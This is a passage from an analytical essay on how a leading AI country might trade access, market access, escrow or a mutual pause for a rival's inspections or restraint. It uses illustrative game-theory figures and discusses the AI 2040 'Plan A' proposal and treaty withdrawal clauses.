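Matching the terms makes a close rival willing to sign, but the leader gets very little. At four months, the inspections are worth less than the 7 the leader spends on providing the model. The leader can ask for more while the inspections last, since the rival would accept any burden below 100 a year. Matched terms therefore suit short, demanding concessions, such as a thorough inspection of one large training run.

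Concessions that end when the rival catches up don't suit a leader worried about what the rival will do with a dangerous system, because the inspections end just as the rival gets one. Some concessions also have effects that can't be undone when they end. Inspectors will remember what they saw, and a rival that slowed down can't recover the lost months.

If the rival agrees to slow down, the agreement should end on the date the rival would have caught up without the deal. If it ended when the rival actually caught up, a rival that halved its pace would wait 14 months instead of seven, and for one that stopped completely, the agreement would never end. The two governments have to settle the end date before signing, although their estimates may differ by several months.

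### Keep renewing the benefit

With continuing access, the two sides can renew the exchange every year. At a lag of seven months, access adds about a third of the yearly benefit at the frontier, as calculated earlier, so the rival should keep accepting a concession that costs it less than that. If the frontier benefit is 100 a year and the concession costs 20 a year, the rival gains from the deal at any lag above 3.9 months. Once the frontier benefit has doubled to 200, that threshold falls to 1.8 months.

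Continuing access adds nothing once the rival catches up. It also loses value if the frontier stalls, because it then amounts to access to one last model, which the rival is approaching. In the running example, a stall just after signing would reduce the three-year value from 276 to about 10, or to about 15 if the rival relied on copying for 80% of its progress and slowed down as the gap closed.

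A leader therefore can't offer continuing access in exchange for a mutual pause, because the pause stops the progress that makes the access valuable. It could trade access for inspections, or for a limit on one dangerous use of AI, as long as its other models kept improving.

### Offer something the rival cannot build

Market access, security assurances and a vote on how the leader uses its systems keep their value no matter how soon the rival could catch up. Permanent market access worth $5.7 billion a year would be as valuable to the rival as getting access seven months earlier to a model that brings in $100 billion a year.

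They also make the rival's promise easier to believe. If the rival stops the inspections, the leader can close its market, and the rival loses something it still wants. Russia's 1993 bargain worked partly this way, though Russia did not keep all of its promises.

Market access, security assurances and votes are not AI benefits in the narrow sense, and any large economy could offer market access, whether or not it led in AI. Including market access also exposes the AI agreement to trade disputes, as the H20 talks showed. The value of a security assurance depends on the rival's trust in it, which is lowest when the leader is pulling ahead. A vote is more durable if the rules make it hard to revoke, but the leader gives up some control over its own programme by granting one.

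### Offer early, and make the promise last

An early offer buys more, but the rival may break the agreement once it has caught up and no longer needs the benefit.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question: why do states fight when a bargain could leave both better off? One of his answers was that a state growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones. The declining state expects this and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. Robert Powell generalised the argument in 2006. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts so fast that the change in what one side could win by fighting exceeds what both sides save by staying at peace. The rising side then can't give enough now to make up for what the other will lose later.

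An offer of AI benefits has the same structure even when nobody is considering war. Suppose a rival five years behind can get the benefit by accepting permanent inspections that cost it 30 a year. It would gain 393 and give up 300, so it signs. On the day it catches up, it has received the entire benefit and still owes inspections that would cost it 300. It will end them unless it would lose more than 300 by breaking its word.

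The leader should therefore count on only five years of inspections, even if the treaty calls them permanent. That is still far more than the seven months it could expect from a closer rival, so offering early helps even if the leader doesn't trust the rival at all. But offering early doesn't guarantee agreement. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the plan failed.

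Some people would widen the lead before making an offer. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop distillation and the evasion of export controls, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. In the running example, a lead of that length would raise the value of a threshold model from 57 to between 95 and 181. But the leader gets no concession while it waits, and if export controls mainly push China to build its own chips, the later offer could be worth less than one made today.

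In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recommends instead that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If most of China's progress comes from copying, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would risk less by moving first. But a rival that does most of its own research could overtake the United States during the slowdown.

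#### Staged exchange, deposits and shares

Negotiators can try to make the rival's promise last longer, most simply by exchanging in stages, with a month of access for each month of inspections. Neither side then gains much by taking the benefit and leaving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes introducing its restrictions in stages, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Staging protects both sides until the rival catches up, but it can't keep the inspections going after that, because the rival no longer wants the access the leader is offering.

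Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they agreed to do, could in principle cover the later years. Suppose the rival deposits money and receives the interest only while it allows inspections that cost it 5 a year. If the inspections are permanent, the rival never gets the deposit back, so it loses only the interest by breaking the deal. At 4% interest, the deposit would have to be at least 125 to deter the rival from doing so, more than twice the value of the seven-month offer.

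The deposit works better if the leader makes it. A fund of 125 that pays the rival 5 a year for as long as the inspections continue would just cover their burden. At a discount rate of 10%, tying up the money costs the leader 12.5 a year, and the inspections are worth 20. But the leader is then paying for inspections with cash, and both governments have to trust whoever holds the fund. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, which gives China a reason not to.

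Irrevocable shares in the leader's AI companies reassure a rival that fears the leader will cut it off, but they give the rival no reason to keep its own promise, because the leader can't take them back. The leader could instead transfer a few shares each year for as long as the inspections continue. Then only the shares not yet transferred would give the rival a reason to keep its promise, and they would lose value if competition from the rival's own companies eroded the profits of the leader's companies.

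### Exchange restraint for restraint

These remedies are meant to compensate for a shift in power, while a mutual pause is meant to stop it. Each country holds back in exchange for the other doing the same, and the main benefit is that both avoid a dangerous race. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. None of that gain comes from the leader's technology, so it doesn't disappear when the rival catches up.

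The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Six authors published it in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, told as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

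Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, explains its terms. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. Until the pause, companies keep training better models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. Other states join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

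China's main reward is an enforced tie in a race it is losing. According to the plan's text, quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the United States in 2029 has a lead in capability and an advantage in computing power "which will compound the lead". The deal requires companies to publish their algorithms, so China catches up in research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports that China's share of the world's computing power also rises, from 8% before the deal to 20% by 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%.

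The delay rule applies to this reward too, because a tie is worth little to a country that expects to catch up anyway. One of the plan's authors conceded in a reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that the argument for why China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't see the danger of being a few months behind. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to want one. So when the catch-up time is short, the case for Plan A holds only if both governments fear the race itself.

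The United States may also find the offer too generous. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones the United States would be most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. This objection is serious while the American lead is large, but it weakens as the lead shrinks because the United States has less to give up.

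The two governments would also have to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that also applies in the United States. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by such contests, and that any procedure one country liked would probably be unacceptable to the other. The plan's author replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present one. It may, but China would accept inspections without knowing what limits would follow.

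#### What happens if one side breaks the pause

Under Plan A, each country's main sanction is the ability to destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China's data centres would be in Canada, within American reach, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States. This is a form of escrow in which each side holds the other's most valuable machines.

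Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own, or it could keep its own and race. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the victim from punishing the cheater. Each side would also have more to lose every year, since the plan puts factories and robots within the other side's reach as well.

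Carrying out the threat also would not let the United States take back everything it has given. Each country keeps a reserve of chips that reflects its position before the deal, so if both carried out the threat, China would fall back from about half of America's computing power to a tenth. But China would keep the published algorithms and probably much of America's chip technology.

### How long a pause can hold

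A pause freezes the capability gap, but the catch-up time still falls if both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats two years into the pause starts from the same capability as on the first day, but with 16 times as much computing power. It would reach the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months instead of 12.

Gan combines this with a game between two governments. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitoring reveals the cheating in time, the other side restarts its programme and both get 1.0. A government deciding whether to cheat therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It complies if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, the 32% mentioned earlier.

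As the catch-up time falls during the pause, the cost of enough monitoring rises, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time after cheating begins (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Does cooperation still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
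| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to Gan's minimum of 6.9 months. Better monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but both countries would rather race than accept its cost. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

Exchanging restraint instead of access avoids the shrinking benefit, but a short catch-up time still leaves both sides little time to react to a secret advance. Close rivals may have even less time, because a follower that copies less slows down less as it approaches the leader. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5 if copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%.

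When the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough, but if a lead became decisive only after a year's worth of full-speed progress, the agreement could hold until month 12.4. A pause between equals is therefore possible only if small leads don't matter much. RAND found that leads can either fade or compound, which doesn't settle whether small ones matter.

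#### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The date depends heavily on Gan's illustrative payoffs, which are the same for both countries, and on the assumptions that monitoring never produces a false alarm, the other side can restart at once, and the governments can't renegotiate. Gan also assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

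The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader and still reaches the most advanced AI after the leader does, because the leader resumes after three years and moves faster. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

Negotiators can influence some of these numbers. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. A two-month delay in restarting ends cooperation earlier, at month 10.9, so a country in a pause should keep its laboratories ready to resume. Gan's most useful suggestion may be that both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it. In the example, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause worth more and cheating less tempting. Cooperation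 then lasts until month 25.5.

Limiting the growth of computing power should help even more, because that growth shortens the catch-up time. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about Plan A, in which total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion that followed would therefore be about 600 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. But better software is easier to steal or hide than a data centre, and it may produce models that are harder to monitor.

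### Decide in advance how the agreement ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None had criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and most only described how a dissatisfied member could leave. A clause that ended inspections when a rival caught up would therefore be unusual, while a fixed expiry date would have much more precedent.

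Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit the computing power used to train AI. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

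A fixed date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that the danger has passed. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to expire could spend the final months preparing to expand. Under matched terms, the rival has the same incentive to prepare for the day the inspections stop. Letting the members decide later is more flexible, but each of them could then demand new concessions for renewing. A rival that has caught up by then will want more than it did at the start.

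Members could also leave Finke's agreement after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members need time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Unlike a secret breach, notice warns the other side. Four months' warning would be valuable because, if computing power kept doubling every six months, Gan's equations imply that a follower could catch up in about one month by the end of a five-year pause.

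The START nuclear treaty required six months' notice to withdraw, which could be too long for a deal that trades access for inspections. A rival seven months from catching up would have to decide whether to leave after only a month of access if it wanted inspections to end when it caught up. If it waited until it caught up to give notice, it would have to accept another six months of inspections for nothing.
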